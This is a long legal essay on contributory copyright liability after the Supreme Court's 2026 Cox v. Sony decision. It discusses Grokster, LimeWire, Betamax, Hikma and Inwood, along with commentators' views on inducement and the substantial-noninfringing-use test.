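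Critics also object to how little the majority explained. Ochoa calls the opinion "nothing more than assertion" and finds no discussion in it of legislative history or public policy. The law professor Sprigman (2026), in *Two-and-a-Half Cheers for Cotropia and Gibson on Cox v. Sony*, complains of an "absence of reasoning." That seems too harsh for the whole opinion, since Thomas cited three precedents for the point that knowledge alone is not enough, but it fairly describes the limit to two routes. Reluctance to expand liability is a reason not to add routes, but it doesn't establish how many already existed.

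### The case for the rule

Band thinks *Grokster* had already replaced the *Gershwin* standard, and he argues that the critics' real disagreement is with *Grokster*. He traces the requirement of culpable intent to *Kalem* and adds that the majority closely followed the interpretation of *Grokster* offered by the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court.

This is a good defense of the intent requirement, which even Sotomayor accepted. It is a much weaker defense of the limit on how to prove intent, where the majority went further than the government had asked. *Kalem* offers little support for that limit either. Justice Holmes wrote there that the film company was liable "on principles recognized in every part of the law," which hardly suggests that copyright has a closed list of routes to liability.

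The majority did not need to limit liability to two routes to rule for Cox, since Sotomayor reached the same result by applying the ordinary common law of aiding and abetting. Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, calls the disagreement between the two opinions narrow, but it could matter more for another defendant. Suppose a company's internal emails show that it hoped a particular group of customers would infringe and kept serving them for that reason. If it never encouraged them to infringe and its service has many lawful uses, the majority's rule protects it, but it could be liable under Sotomayor's approach. The majority decided the case by checking only the two routes, so the limit is part of the holding and binds lower courts.

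Cotropia and Gibson (2026), two other law professors, defend the rule mainly for its results. In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, they concede that the majority mischaracterized precedent and mangled the ordinary meaning of "intent," but they still consider *Cox* a good decision. They argue that the theories lower courts had used against internet providers had "no coherent basis," because those theories confused the conditions of the safe harbor with the common-law rules of liability. They also argue that companies and courts can apply the new standard, and that it gives the right answer for a company that only transmits data.

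The charge of confusion has some merit, because the *Perfect 10* test closely resembles the safe harbor's conditions for hosts. But the courts cannot have taken the material contribution test itself from the safe harbor, because *Gershwin* predates it by 27 years.

Sotomayor objected that under the majority's rule a provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who announced he wanted it for piracy. Cotropia and Gibson accept this, but reply that the same is true of the local power company and of a store that sells ethernet cables. They think a line between innocent and guilty sales of such ordinary things would be impossible to administer.

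Even some critics partly agree with them about clarity. Ochoa says one of the decision's few benefits is a clear rule that lower courts should find fairly easy to apply. Sprigman answers that the rule is workable because it ignores differences in blameworthiness that most people would recognize. He also calls the opinion sloppy because Thomas mentioned only services when describing the tailoring route and gave no reason for leaving out products. Goldstein doubts that companies will gain much certainty. In *Grokster* the Court counted the defendants' failure to develop filters as part of the evidence of inducement, so a provider may still have to worry about what it fails to do. He would have preferred Congress to fix the problem by changing the law on statutory damages.

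### Products and services

A deeper disagreement is over whether court decisions about products should govern services. Sony had no dealings with buyers of its recorders after the sale, and it knew that some of them would infringe but not which ones. Ochoa argues that a service provider is in a different position because its relationship with each user continues. The provider may know nothing about a user at first but later learn that the user intends to infringe, which raises the question of whether it must end the relationship. Ochoa faults the majority for not addressing this difference.

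Cotropia and Gibson respond in a longer article, which Sprigman reviews and quotes. They think the distinction between products and services is largely irrelevant, and that what matters is whether a company can stop people from infringing with its technology without also interfering with lawful uses. Sony could have stopped infringement only by taking the recorder off the market. An internet provider has more control because it can disconnect a customer, but it cannot reliably tell an infringing transmission from a lawful one. It cannot even verify that the transmission reported in a notice happened. YouTube, however, can watch the video identified in a notice and take it down.

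This is a better argument for Cox than anything in the majority opinion, and it answers much of Ochoa's point. A continuing relationship gives a provider a chance to act, but Cox's only effective option was to cut off a whole household or hospital. Sprigman also finds the argument persuasive, but he notes that the principle comes from the professors' reading of the opinion's subtext, and he compares their article to notes for a revised opinion.

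The argument also supports a narrower rule than the one the Court adopted. If the test is whether a company can remove infringing material and leave the rest alone, a host that ignores an accurate notice about one video should be liable. Taken literally, the two-route rule protects that host from contributory liability as long as it has not encouraged the infringement and its service has substantial lawful uses. Cotropia and Gibson acknowledge that the decision leaves hosts' legal position uncertain.

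### Hikma and active inducement

About ten weeks after *Cox*, the Court decided a patent case about inducement. Amarin makes Vascepa, a brand-name heart drug, and Hikma makes a generic version. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Protects ‘Skinny Label’ Generic Drug Pathway* (2026) explains that drugmakers often hold separate patents on different uses of a drug. A generic manufacturer can get approval for a "skinny label" that leaves out the uses still under patent.

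Hikma's label left out a cardiovascular use that Amarin had patented, but many doctors and pharmacists treat brand-name and generic drugs as interchangeable whatever the label covers. Amarin sued Hikma under section 271(b), relying on a combination of statements from Hikma's label, website and press releases. One statement called the product "generic Vascepa." The trial court dismissed the suit, but the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, revived it because a doctor could plausibly read the statements as encouragement to prescribe the drug for the patented use.

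In *Hikma Pharmaceuticals USA Inc. v. Amarin Pharma, Inc* (2026), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Federal Circuit and sent the case back. Justice Jackson wrote that the central question was whether Hikma had actively encouraged infringement, and that it was not enough that doctors could read its statements that way. According to Fed Circuit Blog (2026), she distinguished statements "designed to stimulate others" from the much larger group that could have that effect. She also held that Amarin could not base its claim on omissions or inaction. Hikma had copied the rest of Amarin's label because the law required it to, and she declined to treat that compliance as evidence of inducement.

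According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Holds That To State A Claim For Inducing Patent Infringement* (2026), implicit encouragement can still meet the standard if it is affirmative and clear to the people it is aimed at. Vague language combined with speculation about how others might respond is not enough.

Nixon Peabody's *Supreme Court tightens active steps requirement for skinny label inducement claims* (2026) notes that Jackson drew on *Grokster*, *Global-Tech* and *Cox* for the requirement of active steps. The Court had thus brought inducement from patent law into copyright law in 2005, then applied part of the copyright version to patents in 2026. Mayer Brown considers the analysis equally applicable to copyright. Crouch had anticipated the connection on the day *Cox* was decided, calling the decision's treatment of knowledge a troubling signal for the brand-name company.

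*Hikma* does not settle whether copyright should have only two routes. Amarin sued under a subsection that expressly requires active inducement, so the Court had no reason to consider what the common law might add. But the case helps show where the justices disagreed in *Cox*. Jackson had joined Sotomayor in rejecting the two-route limit, and she then wrote a demanding account of inducement that Thomas and the rest of the majority joined. The justices appear to agree on what inducement requires, but they disagree about whether a copyright owner who cannot prove it should have another way to win.

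### Inwood and trademark law

Trademark law has a rule much like the one the Court rejected in *Cox*. In *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982), Ives sold a drug under the trademark Cyclospasmol, and generic manufacturers sold their versions in capsules of the same colors. Some pharmacists dispensed the generic capsules under Ives's trademark. Ives sued the manufacturers for contributing to the pharmacists' infringement.

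In *Inwood*, the Court explained that a manufacturer is liable if it intentionally induces someone to infringe a trademark, or if it "continues to supply its product" to someone it knows or has reason to know is infringing. Ochoa points out that the second ground is virtually identical to the Fourth Circuit rule that the Court disapproved in *Cox*. If anything, *Inwood* is harsher, because "reason to know" sounds like a negligence standard.

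The comparison with trademark law complicates the majority's argument. Judges developed contributory liability there too, so the Supreme Court has not always waited for Congress to write such rules. And if continuing to supply a known infringer is enough for liability in trademark law, it is harder to argue that similar conduct can never be enough in copyright.

The same clause of the Constitution authorizes copyrights and patents, and both give people a financial incentive to create new things. Trademark law rests on Congress's power over interstate commerce and aims to prevent consumer confusion and protect a producer's reputation. Ochoa thinks a court could use these differences to keep *Inwood* separate from *Cox*, but he sees no good reason to apply general principles of secondary liability differently to copyrights and trademarks.

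The Court had separated copyright and trademark law before. In a footnote in *Betamax*, Stevens declined to apply *Inwood* because the two were fundamentally different. He called the *Inwood* standard "narrow" and wrote that the claim against Sony would have been easy to reject under it, since Sony did not supply recorders to identified individuals whom it knew to be infringing. Cox came closer to doing that, though it could identify only accounts and not the people using them. The footnote suggests that in 1984 the Court thought contributory liability was, if anything, broader in copyright than in trademark law, but after *Cox* it is narrower.

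None of the justices mentioned *Inwood* in *Cox*. Only the Supreme Court can overrule it, so it still binds the lower courts. Ochoa predicts that defendants will ask those courts to read it narrowly, and that the appeals courts will probably split over whether *Cox* changed trademark law. After *Hikma*, Law360's *Cox, Hikma Rulings Set Stage For Trademark Liability Fights* described trademark law as separate, with an "older, potentially broader rule" for intermediaries. Under *Inwood*, an online marketplace that knowingly keeps serving a seller of counterfeit handbags can be contributorily liable to the trademark owner. If the seller switches to pirated DVDs, the marketplace is not contributorily liable to the copyright owner unless it encouraged the piracy.

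## Inducement

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), Justice Thomas wrote that a provider induces infringement if it "actively encourages infringement through specific acts." He added little explanation, so most of what is known about the rule still comes from *Grokster*. There, film studios, record companies and music publishers sued two software companies, Grokster and StreamCast, which had tried to attract Napster's users while Napster was fighting its own lawsuit.

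### Software without a central index

Napster could search its own servers to see which files its users were offering. Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let users find and share files in much the same way, but without an index kept by the company.

Grokster's program used the FastTrack system, which turned some users' computers into "supernodes." A supernode collected temporary lists of the files on the computers connected to it. When someone searched for a song, the request went to a supernode, which checked its lists and could pass the request to other supernodes. If it found the song, it sent back the location, and the user's computer copied the file directly from the computer that had it. StreamCast's program, Morpheus, used the Gnutella network. Some versions of Gnutella had no supernodes, and each computer passed the request to others.

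Justice Souter, writing for the Supreme Court, explained that searches and files did not pass through any central point, so the companies did not know when someone copied a particular file. They did know roughly how people used the software. A statistician working for the studios found that copyrighted works made up nearly 90 percent of the files available on FastTrack. The companies disputed his methods but conceded that most downloads infringed.

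The Ninth Circuit nevertheless ruled for the companies in 2004. It read *Betamax* to mean that the distributor of a product with substantial lawful uses is liable only if it knows of specific infringement while contributing to it, and fails to act. The software had lawful uses, such as sharing Shakespeare's plays or songs by musicians who wanted free publicity. The studios had notified the companies of 8 million copyrighted files, but as Ochoa points out, the companies had no control over the software once they distributed it. The court also thought the companies had not materially contributed to the infringement, because the users found, copied and stored the files themselves. It rejected vicarious liability because the companies could not supervise anyone.

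The Congressional Research Service notes that copyright owners had won earlier file-sharing cases, and that *Grokster* was the first in which a court accepted the *Betamax* defense for such software. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, a company could protect itself from liability by designing a network it couldn't monitor.

### The 2005 rule

The Supreme Court unanimously threw out that ruling. It held that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that results. A copyright owner must prove this object by "clear expression or other affirmative steps taken to foster infringement," and must also show that people who received the device used it to infringe.

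Souter's main examples of affirmative steps were advertising an infringing use and instructing people how to infringe. He also cited a patent case in which salespeople had demonstrated an infringing use to customers. Sony had advertised that buyers of its video recorder could record their favorite shows or "build a library" of programs, but neither use necessarily infringed. Souter added that a company does not induce infringement merely by knowing that its customers infringe or by offering ordinary technical support and product updates.

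The companies' most promising argument was that the studios had not shown that the companies ever sent users a message encouraging infringement. Souter thought they had, but he explained that a message matters mainly because it reveals the sender's purpose. StreamCast had drafted advertisements aimed at Napster users, and in one it asked what they would do to "get around" Napster's coming fees. Nobody had established whether StreamCast released these advertisements, but they were evidence of its purpose either way. Souter wrote that proving a company sent out a message is the "preeminent but not exclusive" way to show that it took active steps to bring about infringement.

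The companies also argued that the lower courts had ruled only on the current versions of their software, so their earlier conduct was not part of the case. Souter replied that inducement covers more than encouraging a particular person to infringe. Distributing software is itself wrongful if the company intends and encourages people to infringe with it. A company can therefore be liable for infringement by users who never saw its advertising, and it cannot erase its original purpose by releasing a new version.

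### The evidence against Grokster and StreamCast

Souter gave the most weight to the companies' pursuit of Napster's users. StreamCast had distributed OpenNap, a program compatible with Napster's, and planned to use it to promote Morpheus. An executive wrote that the company would be ready "to capture the flood of their 32 million users" when Napster started charging or a court shut it down. StreamCast's chief technology officer wrote that the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued," because that was the best way to get in the news.

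There was less evidence against Grokster. It had a Napster-compatible program named Swaptor, and it had put code in its website so that people searching the web for "Napster" would find Grokster. It also sent users a newsletter with links to articles about the popular copyrighted music they could get with its software. Both companies answered emails from users who wanted help playing copyrighted movies they had downloaded, though Grokster's founder said he often had not read these emails fully before answering. Souter counted the answers as encouragement. His exception for technical support is therefore narrow, allowing a company to explain how its software works but not to help someone with a film the company knows is pirated.

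Neither company had tried to develop a filter or any other means of reducing infringement. The Ninth Circuit had considered this irrelevant because the companies had no duty to monitor their users. Souter agreed that this failure could not establish liability alone, but wrote that, combined with the other evidence, it "underscores" the companies' intent. StreamCast had also turned down another company's offer to help monitor infringement and blocked the internet addresses of organizations it believed were trying to monitor its network.

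Souter's last point was about how the companies made money. Both gave the software away and sold advertising that appeared on users' screens while it was running. The more people used the software, the more the companies earned, and most of that use was infringing. Souter wrote that users "seeking Top 40 songs" would far outnumber those looking for a free copy of the *Decameron*. He acknowledged that this evidence "alone would not justify an inference of unlawful intent." Newspapers, broadcasters and search engines also earn more from advertising when more people use them.

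The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts without holding the companies liable, but it hinted strongly at the result by calling their unlawful objective "unmistakable." Grokster closed in November 2005 and agreed to pay $50 million. StreamCast continued to litigate, and the trial court found it liable in 2006.

### Footnote 12

Souter limited the use of the evidence about filters in footnote 12. He wrote that if a device is capable of substantial noninfringing uses, a court needs other evidence of intent and cannot hold the distributor contributorily liable "merely based on a failure to take affirmative steps to prevent infringement."

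Without this limit, *Betamax* would protect almost no one, because someone can nearly always propose a feature that would make a copying device harder to misuse. If leaving out such a feature proved intent, Sony could have been liable for selling a recorder that didn't block the recording of films, however many people used it lawfully. Souter wrote that such a holding would "tread too close" to the protection *Betamax* had given. A company may also have ordinary reasons for not building a filter, such as the cost or a belief that it wouldn't work.

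In *Cox*, Thomas quoted the main part of the footnote but left out both of its conditions. Read alone, his quotation could suggest that a failure to prevent infringement never matters. But it keeps the word "merely," and he did not disapprove the part of *Grokster* that used the software companies' lack of filters as supporting evidence. Sotomayor listed the missing filters among the facts that had made the companies liable. A court can probably still consider a provider's inaction, but only after the copyright owner has produced other evidence that the provider wanted people to infringe.

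### LimeWire

LimeWire was another program for the Gnutella network, released in August 2000. Thirteen record companies sued its maker, Lime Wire LLC, in 2006. In *Arista Records LLC et al v. Lime Wire LLC et al*, Judge Wood (2010) found the company and its chairman, Mark Gorton, liable for inducement without a trial, because she thought no reasonable jury could find otherwise.

The labels relied on two experts. Richard Waterman, a statistician, examined a random sample of 1,800 files available through LimeWire and found that 93 percent were copyrighted or very likely copyrighted. He then logged how often users tried to download each file and estimated that 98.8 percent of requests were for files that LimeWire users had no permission to share. Ellis Horowitz, a computer scientist, studied the program's design and reported that its features were "optimized for downloading popular audio files"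 and that its "Classic Rock" category produced search results with unauthorized recordings. Wood allowed this testimony because Horowitz had described what the features did without giving an opinion on the company's intent.

According to the law firm Skadden's *Arista Records v. Lime Group Summary* (2010), the judge inferred the company's intent from five factors:

- It was aware of substantial infringement by its users.
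- It tried to attract infringing users.
- It tried to enable and assist their infringement.
- Its business depended on infringement.
- It failed to reduce infringement.

Three of the factors closely follow the evidence in *Grokster*: attracting infringers, depending on them for income, and failing to stop them. The company argued on the last factor that it had taken some precautions. It asked users to confirm that they would not infringe, and in 2006 it added a filter that could recognize copyrighted files. But the filter was optional for users, and the court did not consider either measure a meaningful effort.

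The other two factors are harder to square with *Cox*. In the Wood (2011) order, the judge quoted her earlier conclusion that the "massive scale" of the infringement, and the company's knowledge of it, supported a finding of intent. After *Cox*, a court could still mention knowledge as background, since a company can hardly encourage infringement without knowing that people might infringe. But knowledge cannot make up for a lack of encouragement, even when the infringement is enormous. Assisting infringement is also a broad description. It could mean helping a user find a pirated album, which resembles the emails in *Grokster*, or just running a program with a good search function.

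The law professor Eric Goldman made a similar objection at the time. In *LimeWire Smacked Down for Inducing Copyright Infringement*, a post on his blog, he called the five factors "a fancy way of saying" that the company operated a file-sharing system. The Los Angeles Times (2010), however, considered most of them uncontroversial applications of *Grokster*. Goldman is right that a file-sharing company with no bad intent would probably meet several of the factors, but a company can run a file-sharing network without trying to attract infringing users. If the judge had left that factor out, the remaining evidence would have been much closer to what footnote 12 and *Cox* say is not enough.

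The labels won on inducement when they could not yet win on material contribution, which is usually thought to be easier to prove. Wood refused to rule for either side on material contribution because the facts did not yet show whether LimeWire was capable of substantial noninfringing uses. She did not have to decide that question for inducement, because a company that has promoted infringement can't use the *Betamax* defense against an inducement claim. In 2011, she held that her inducement ruling had already established that the infringement was willful, which raised the maximum damages. Gorton settled that May for $105 million.

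### Why courts seldom found inducement

Copyright owners won other inducement cases in these years, including a 2009 decision against Usenet.com, a company that gave subscribers access to online discussion groups where people posted files (Skadden, 2010). But findings of inducement remained uncommon, partly because copyright owners could usually rely on the material contribution test instead before *Cox*. The Motion Picture Association (2025) argued in a brief in *Cox* that the law had long held companies liable for knowingly facilitating infringement "regardless of whether they intend to induce or encourage" it. Owners could prove knowledge by sending notices, but they usually needed the company's own documents to prove inducement.

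Companies also learned from *Grokster* to keep certain statements out of those documents, such as plans to capture Napster's users. Goldman observed that much of the evidence against LimeWire dated from before 2005, and that newer file-sharing systems would not have the same history. Some companies must have decided not to pursue infringing customers, which is what the rule is meant to achieve. Others may have wanted those customers but kept quiet, and a court would have trouble telling the two groups apart.

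For twenty years, judges had little reason to decide exactly what counts as encouragement, because an easier test was available. Now that the easier test is gone, lower courts will have to apply the inducement rule to companies very unlike Grokster, with few earlier decisions to guide them.

### Cox Communications

Inducement was an easy question for the majority, and Thomas dealt with it in three sentences. He wrote that Cox had not in any way induced or encouraged its subscribers to infringe, that the labels had no evidence of "express promotion, marketing, and intent to promote" infringement, and that Cox had "repeatedly discouraged" it by sending warnings, suspending service and terminating accounts. Cox's contract with its subscribers also prohibited them from using their connections to infringe. Even the Fourth Circuit, which upheld the verdict against Cox, had not suggested that Cox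 induced infringement.

Cox did not induce its subscribers to infringe. It sold the same internet connection to everyone, and no evidence at trial showed it seeking out people who wanted to pirate music. When its technicians spoke to suspended subscribers, they advised them to remove the infringing files, whereas Grokster and StreamCast had helped users play theirs.

The third sentence is more doubtful. Earlier in his opinion, Thomas acknowledged that the two sides disagreed about how to characterize Cox's efforts. The labels pointed to the 32 terminations and the employees' messages about protecting revenue, while Cox claimed that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement identified to it. Thomas never explained why he accepted Cox's account. The labels had won at trial, so an appeals court would normally view conflicting evidence in their favor. A jury that read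 "DMCA = reactivate" could reasonably have doubted that Cox was trying very hard to discourage infringement.

The warnings are weak evidence that Cox opposed infringement, because Cox also had reason to send them to gain the protection of the safe harbor. But lax enforcement is also weak evidence that Cox wanted people to infringe. Cox had an obvious reason to keep infringing subscribers because they paid their bills, and it would have collected the same fees if they had all stopped infringing. Grokster and StreamCast would have lost most of their audience if their users had stopped. Their failure to act fits a plan to profit from infringement, while Cox's fits a company that did not much care whether its subscribers infringed. On this evidence, Cox's half-hearted enforcement should have counted for very little in deciding whether it wanted or opposed infringement.

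The distinction could matter if another provider tries to use Thomas's third sentence as a defense. Grokster had also emailed warnings to users after copyright owners threatened it, though it never blocked any users, and the warnings did not help it in the Supreme Court. LimeWire had obtained promises from its users not to infringe. Routine warnings do not undo a company's earlier advertising to pirates. Thomas mentioned Cox's warnings after finding no evidence of promotion, and nothing in his opinion suggests they would have saved Cox if there had been any.

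Sotomayor warned that Cox was now free to abandon its system of warnings and suspensions. Under footnote 12, doing so would not amount to inducement, because Cox would still only be failing to prevent infringement. Advertising the change would be riskier, since Sotomayor noted that even under the majority's rule, an internet provider could be liable if it promotes its service as "infringement friendly." An advertisement promising that the provider ignores copyright notices might well induce infringement.

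### Inducement without advertising

The rule is less clear when a company says nothing in public. *Grokster* did not require advertising, since Souter called a message the main way to prove active steps but not the only one. The majority in *Cox* cited *Grokster* with approval, but some of its wording gives defendants an argument for a stricter rule. Souter had written that active steps "show" an affirmative intent that people infringe. Thomas, describing the patent rule that he treated as parallel, wrote that a party must "express" that intent. An internal email can show what a company intends without expressing it to any customer. Thomas gave no sign that he meant the different verb to change the law, so a lower court should be cautious about reading much into it.

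The design of a service is probably the best substitute for advertising as evidence of intent. Under *Betamax*, a court cannot infer intent solely from the design of a product with substantial lawful uses, but it can consider design together with other evidence. Sotomayor wrote that an internet provider could still be liable under the majority's view if it designs its service to facilitate infringement. However, most useful features help both lawful and unlawful users. A search box, for example, makes it easier to find both pirated songs and songs that musicians are giving away. StreamCast's decision to block the organizations monitoring its network is stronger evidence, because it was an active step that helped to hide infringement.

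A company's revenue model is much weaker evidence of intent. It remains relevant, since Thomas mentioned that the "principal object" of the business models in *Grokster* was the use of the software to download copyrighted works. But Souter had said that advertising income could not prove intent on its own, and many lawful websites earn more when people use them more. It would be stronger evidence if a company charged extra for something that only an infringer would want.

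Ignored infringement notices are likely to cause the most litigation. Ochoa predicts that copyright owners will now argue that a company's knowledge of specific infringing material supports an inference that it meant to induce infringement. He writes that *Cox*, taken literally, rules out this inference unless the company also took affirmative steps to promote infringement. He adds that one court has already distinguished *Cox* on similar grounds, which he considers tenuous. The literal reading is hard to avoid, though, because the labels' case against Cox consisted largely of ignored notices, and Cox should have lost if continuing to serve a known infringer counts as encouraging infringement.

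Copyright owners will probably try to combine these kinds of evidence, arguing that a company ignored notices, built no filter and earned more as infringement grew. *Grokster* gives them some support, since Souter considered the whole record and let weaker evidence reinforce stronger evidence. But the stronger evidence there was that the companies had courted Napster's users, and the missing filters and advertising income helped to confirm why they had done so. Without a comparable act, the combination would describe many ordinary websites that carry advertising and let users post material. *Hikma* also makes the argument harder, because the Court refused to let a patent owner base an inducement claim on omissions.

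On the most natural reading of the three decisions, a copyright owner must prove at least one act by which the company actively encouraged infringement, though the act need not be an advertisement. A company that wants infringing customers could therefore build a service they will like and let them find it by themselves. If the service also has substantial lawful uses, the owner may be unable to prove inducement, even if everyone involved understands what the company is hoping for.

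## A service tailored to infringement

A copyright owner who can't show that a provider encouraged infringement can still win by showing that the service is tailored to infringement. In *Cox*, the Supreme Court defined such a service as one "not capable of 'substantial' or 'commercially significant' noninfringing uses." The evidence is what people can do with the service, so the owner doesn't need an incriminating email or advertisement. The two quoted phrases come from the *Betamax* decision, where the Court used them to explain why a company was not liable.

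### The Betamax case

In *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.*, Stevens (1984) described a video recorder with its own tuner, which could tape one channel while the owner watched another. A timer could switch the machine on and off when nobody was home. Viewers could leave out commercials by pausing the recording, or fast-forward through them later.

Universal Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony and several retailers in 1976. They argued that people who taped their programs were infringing and that Sony was responsible because it had sold them the Betamax recorder. They sought money and an injunction against making and marketing the recorder, but no relief against the people who taped. The trial judge ruled for Sony, and the Ninth Circuit reversed.

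Ochoa reports that Americans owned about 800,000 video recorders at the time of the trial. By January 1983, when the Supreme Court heard the case, companies had sold about 10 million. The justices first voted 5–4 against Sony, and Justice Blackmun began writing the majority opinion while Justice Stevens worked on a dissent. Justice O'Connor could not agree with Blackmun's draft, so the Court heard the case again that October, and she changed her vote. Sony won 5–4 on January 17, 1984. Stevens wrote for the majority, and Blackmun dissented with Justices Marshall, Powell and Rehnquist.

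### Why lawful uses protected Sony

No copyright precedent made a seller liable just for knowing that some buyers would infringe. The studios relied on *Kalem*, but Stevens answered that Kalem had supplied the infringing film itself, whereas Betamax owners got the programs from the studios' own broadcasts. He turned instead to the staple article rule in section 271(c) of the Patent Act.

The rule keeps a patent owner from controlling who sells an ordinary product, such as the salt tablets that fit a patented dispenser. Stevens wrote that holding the seller liable would normally amount to bringing the product within the patent monopoly. He quoted the warning in *Henry v. A. B. Dick* that such liability "would block the wheels of commerce." Thomas later cited the same case as an example of inducement.

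In copyright, the rule also protects other copyright owners. Universal and Disney together owned well below 10 percent of television programming, so a victory for them would also have affected the producers and viewers of the rest. Many of those producers welcomed home recording because it enlarged their audiences. Stevens wrote that a copyright owner suing a seller of copying equipment could not win unless the relief affected only that owner's programs or the owner spoke for virtually all copyright owners with an interest in the outcome.

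This reasoning applies fairly well to *Cox*. The record labels wanted Cox to disconnect subscribers who shared the labels' songs, but the same connections carried films, games and news from companies that had no complaint about Cox and wanted to reach those households.

### The two lawful uses

Sony and the studios each surveyed several hundred Betamax owners in 1978. Both surveys found that most owners used the machine mainly for "time-shifting," or recording a program, watching it once at a later time and erasing it. Stevens concluded that time-shifting was lawful whether the copyright owner consented or objected.

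The evidence of consent came from many kinds of broadcasters. Representatives of professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey testified that they did not mind people recording their games at home. Sports made up 7.3 percent of Betamax use in Sony's survey. The head of a religious broadcasters' association and several educational agencies gave similar evidence. Fred Rogers, the host of the children's program *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*, testified that he was glad parents could record his show and watch it with their children. In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd*, Breyer (2005) cited another survey from the Betamax case, in which sports, religious and educational programs accounted for roughly 9 percent of all recordings.

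For programs whose owners objected, Stevens relied on fair use, the defense that allows some copying without permission. Copying an entire work usually counts against fair use, but it mattered less here because people were recording at home for their own use and the studios had already invited them to watch the whole program for free. Because the copying was noncommercial, the studios had to show it was likely to harm the market for their programs.

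The studios could not show that time-shifting was likely to cause them much harm. They admitted that they had suffered none so far, and their experts conceded that time-shifting would cause "not a great deal of harm" if people did not keep the tapes. The studios predicted that advertisers would pay less because ratings would miss people who watched recordings, but the trial judge found that the ratings companies could already count them. In Sony's survey, more than 80 percent of owners watched at least as much regular television as they had before buying the machine.

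Blackmun thought this extended fair use too far. In his view, the doctrine mainly protected productive uses, such as scholarship and criticism, which give the public something beyond the original work. A person who tapes a film to watch later adds nothing to it. He knew of no case in which a court had found it fair use to copy a work only for the copier's own benefit.

Many Betamax owners also kept libraries of tapes. Stevens did not decide whether that was lawful, because he only needed to find enough lawful uses. The fair use ruling made the machine's main use lawful even when a program's owner had not consented. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether the 9 percent of recordings made with consent would have been enough on their own.

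### Three wordings of the test

Ochoa points out that Stevens worded the test three different ways in three consecutive sentences, none of which exactly matches the patent statute's phrase, "suitable for substantial noninfringing use." The differences could matter for a service with only a little lawful use, though they did not matter for a machine that people used mostly for time-shifting.

A hypothetical file-sharing service handles 20 million transfers a month, of which 1 million (5 percent) are lawful. Most of the lawful users share public-domain books and free recordings through free accounts. The company earns $1 million a month from subscriptions, but only $5,000 of that comes from lawful users.

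| Wording | What a court might look at | The example | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "widely used for legitimate, unobjectionable purposes" | How people use the service now | 1 transfer in 20 is lawful | Fails |
| "capable of substantial noninfringing uses" | How people use it now and could use it later | 1 million lawful transfers a month, with room to grow | Passes |
| "capable of commercially significant noninfringing uses" | The commercial importance of lawful use | $5,000 of $1 million in revenue | Fails |

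If the lawful users were instead small film studios paying $300,000 a month, the service would probably pass under the third wording too, even with the same share of lawful transfers.

After the sentence about wide use, Stevens wrote that a product "need merely be capable" of substantial noninfringing uses. Wide lawful use is therefore enough to protect a seller, but it isn't required.

The meaning of "commercially significant" is less clear. It cannot require lawful users to run a business, because Stevens held that private, noncommercial recording at home "plainly" met the standard. In a footnote that Breyer later quoted, Stevens wrote that enough producers had consented to recording to create "a substantial market for a noninfringing use" of the machine. This suggests that a court should ask how much demand there is for a product's lawful uses. The $5,000 would then be relevant but not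 decisive evidence.

Stevens declined to say how much lawful use was enough, and Thomas did not say either. He adopted Justice Ginsburg's formula from *Grokster*, which joins "substantial" and "commercially significant" with "or." In ordinary English, a service that is "not capable of" one thing or another is capable of neither. If the two terms mean different things, a service with substantial lawful uses is not tailored to infringement even if those uses bring in almost no money. But Thomas may have regarded the terms as equivalent.

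### Ginsburg and Breyer on the 10 percent

The software in *Grokster* was close to the 5 percent example. According to Breyer, the studios' own expert classified 75 percent of the available files as infringing and another 15 percent as likely infringing, leaving about 10 percent. The studios asked the Court to hold that a product used "principally" for infringement failed the *Betamax* test. Justice Souter's majority declined to decide this because the evidence of inducement was enough to reverse (opinions reproduced by FindLaw). Six of the nine justices discussed it anyway in two separate opinions, three on each side.

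Ginsburg, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Kennedy, thought the lower courts were wrong to rule for the software companies without a trial. The companies had relied mostly on written statements that she considered anecdotal. One witness had searched for the Declaration of Independence on Morpheus and downloaded a copy. Richard Prelinger, who let anyone copy the films in his archive, had stated that he welcomed people sharing them through Grokster, but he later told a lawyer who asked what Grokster was that he had "no understanding of Grokster."

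Ginsburg also wrote that a large number of lawful copies might not be substantial if the total volume of sharing "dwarfed" it. She doubted the 10 percent figure because the expert had too little information to tell what those files were or whether they infringed. She did not conclude that the software failed the test, but wanted the lower court to reconsider the issue on a fuller record if inducement did not resolve the case.

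Breyer, joined by Stevens and O'Connor, thought that Grokster had already passed the *Betamax* test. He compared the 10 percent of apparently lawful files with the 9 percent of authorized recordings in *Betamax*. He also stressed that the word "capable" covers future uses. He wrote that a figure like 10 percent might be too low "if fixed for all time," but was enough if lawful use had a reasonable prospect of growing. He expected people to use such software for research data, public-domain films, free programs and news broadcasts. In his view, a product fails the test only if people will use it "almost exclusively" to infringe.

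Breyer did require the future lawful uses to be plausible, not just theoretically possible. His example was a descrambler, a device for watching scrambled television signals, which the rule would not protect even if someone could think of a lawful use for it.

The two opinions partly continued the argument from 1984. Stevens, who had written *Betamax*, and O'Connor, who had supplied the fifth vote, joined Breyer. Rehnquist, who had dissented, joined Ginsburg.

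Breyer's comparison between 9 and 10 percent is weaker than it looks. The *Betamax* figure measured recordings people had made, while the *Grokster* figure measured files available to download. Infringing files may be more popular, as the expert evidence about LimeWire later suggested, so the lawful share of downloads can be lower than the lawful share of files. The 9 percent in *Betamax* also left out all the recordings that were lawful because of fair use. Ginsburg added that the *Grokster* plaintiffs owned or controlled 75 percent of the files in the survey, whereas Universal and Disney had owned only a small share of television programming.

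Breyer had a better argument about the harm a stricter test would do. An inventor might have to defend business plans, profit estimates and technical forecasts at trial, and could owe enormous statutory damages if the court disagreed. This would discourage people from developing products that had many lawful uses but no sales figures yet.

Ginsburg also accepted that future uses count, since she asked whether there was "a reasonable prospect" that they would develop. She and Breyer disagreed mainly over how much evidence a company needed. For the imaginary service with 5 percent lawful use, Breyer would probably be satisfied by a believable account of how lawful sharing could grow. Ginsburg would want stronger proof that this growth was likely.

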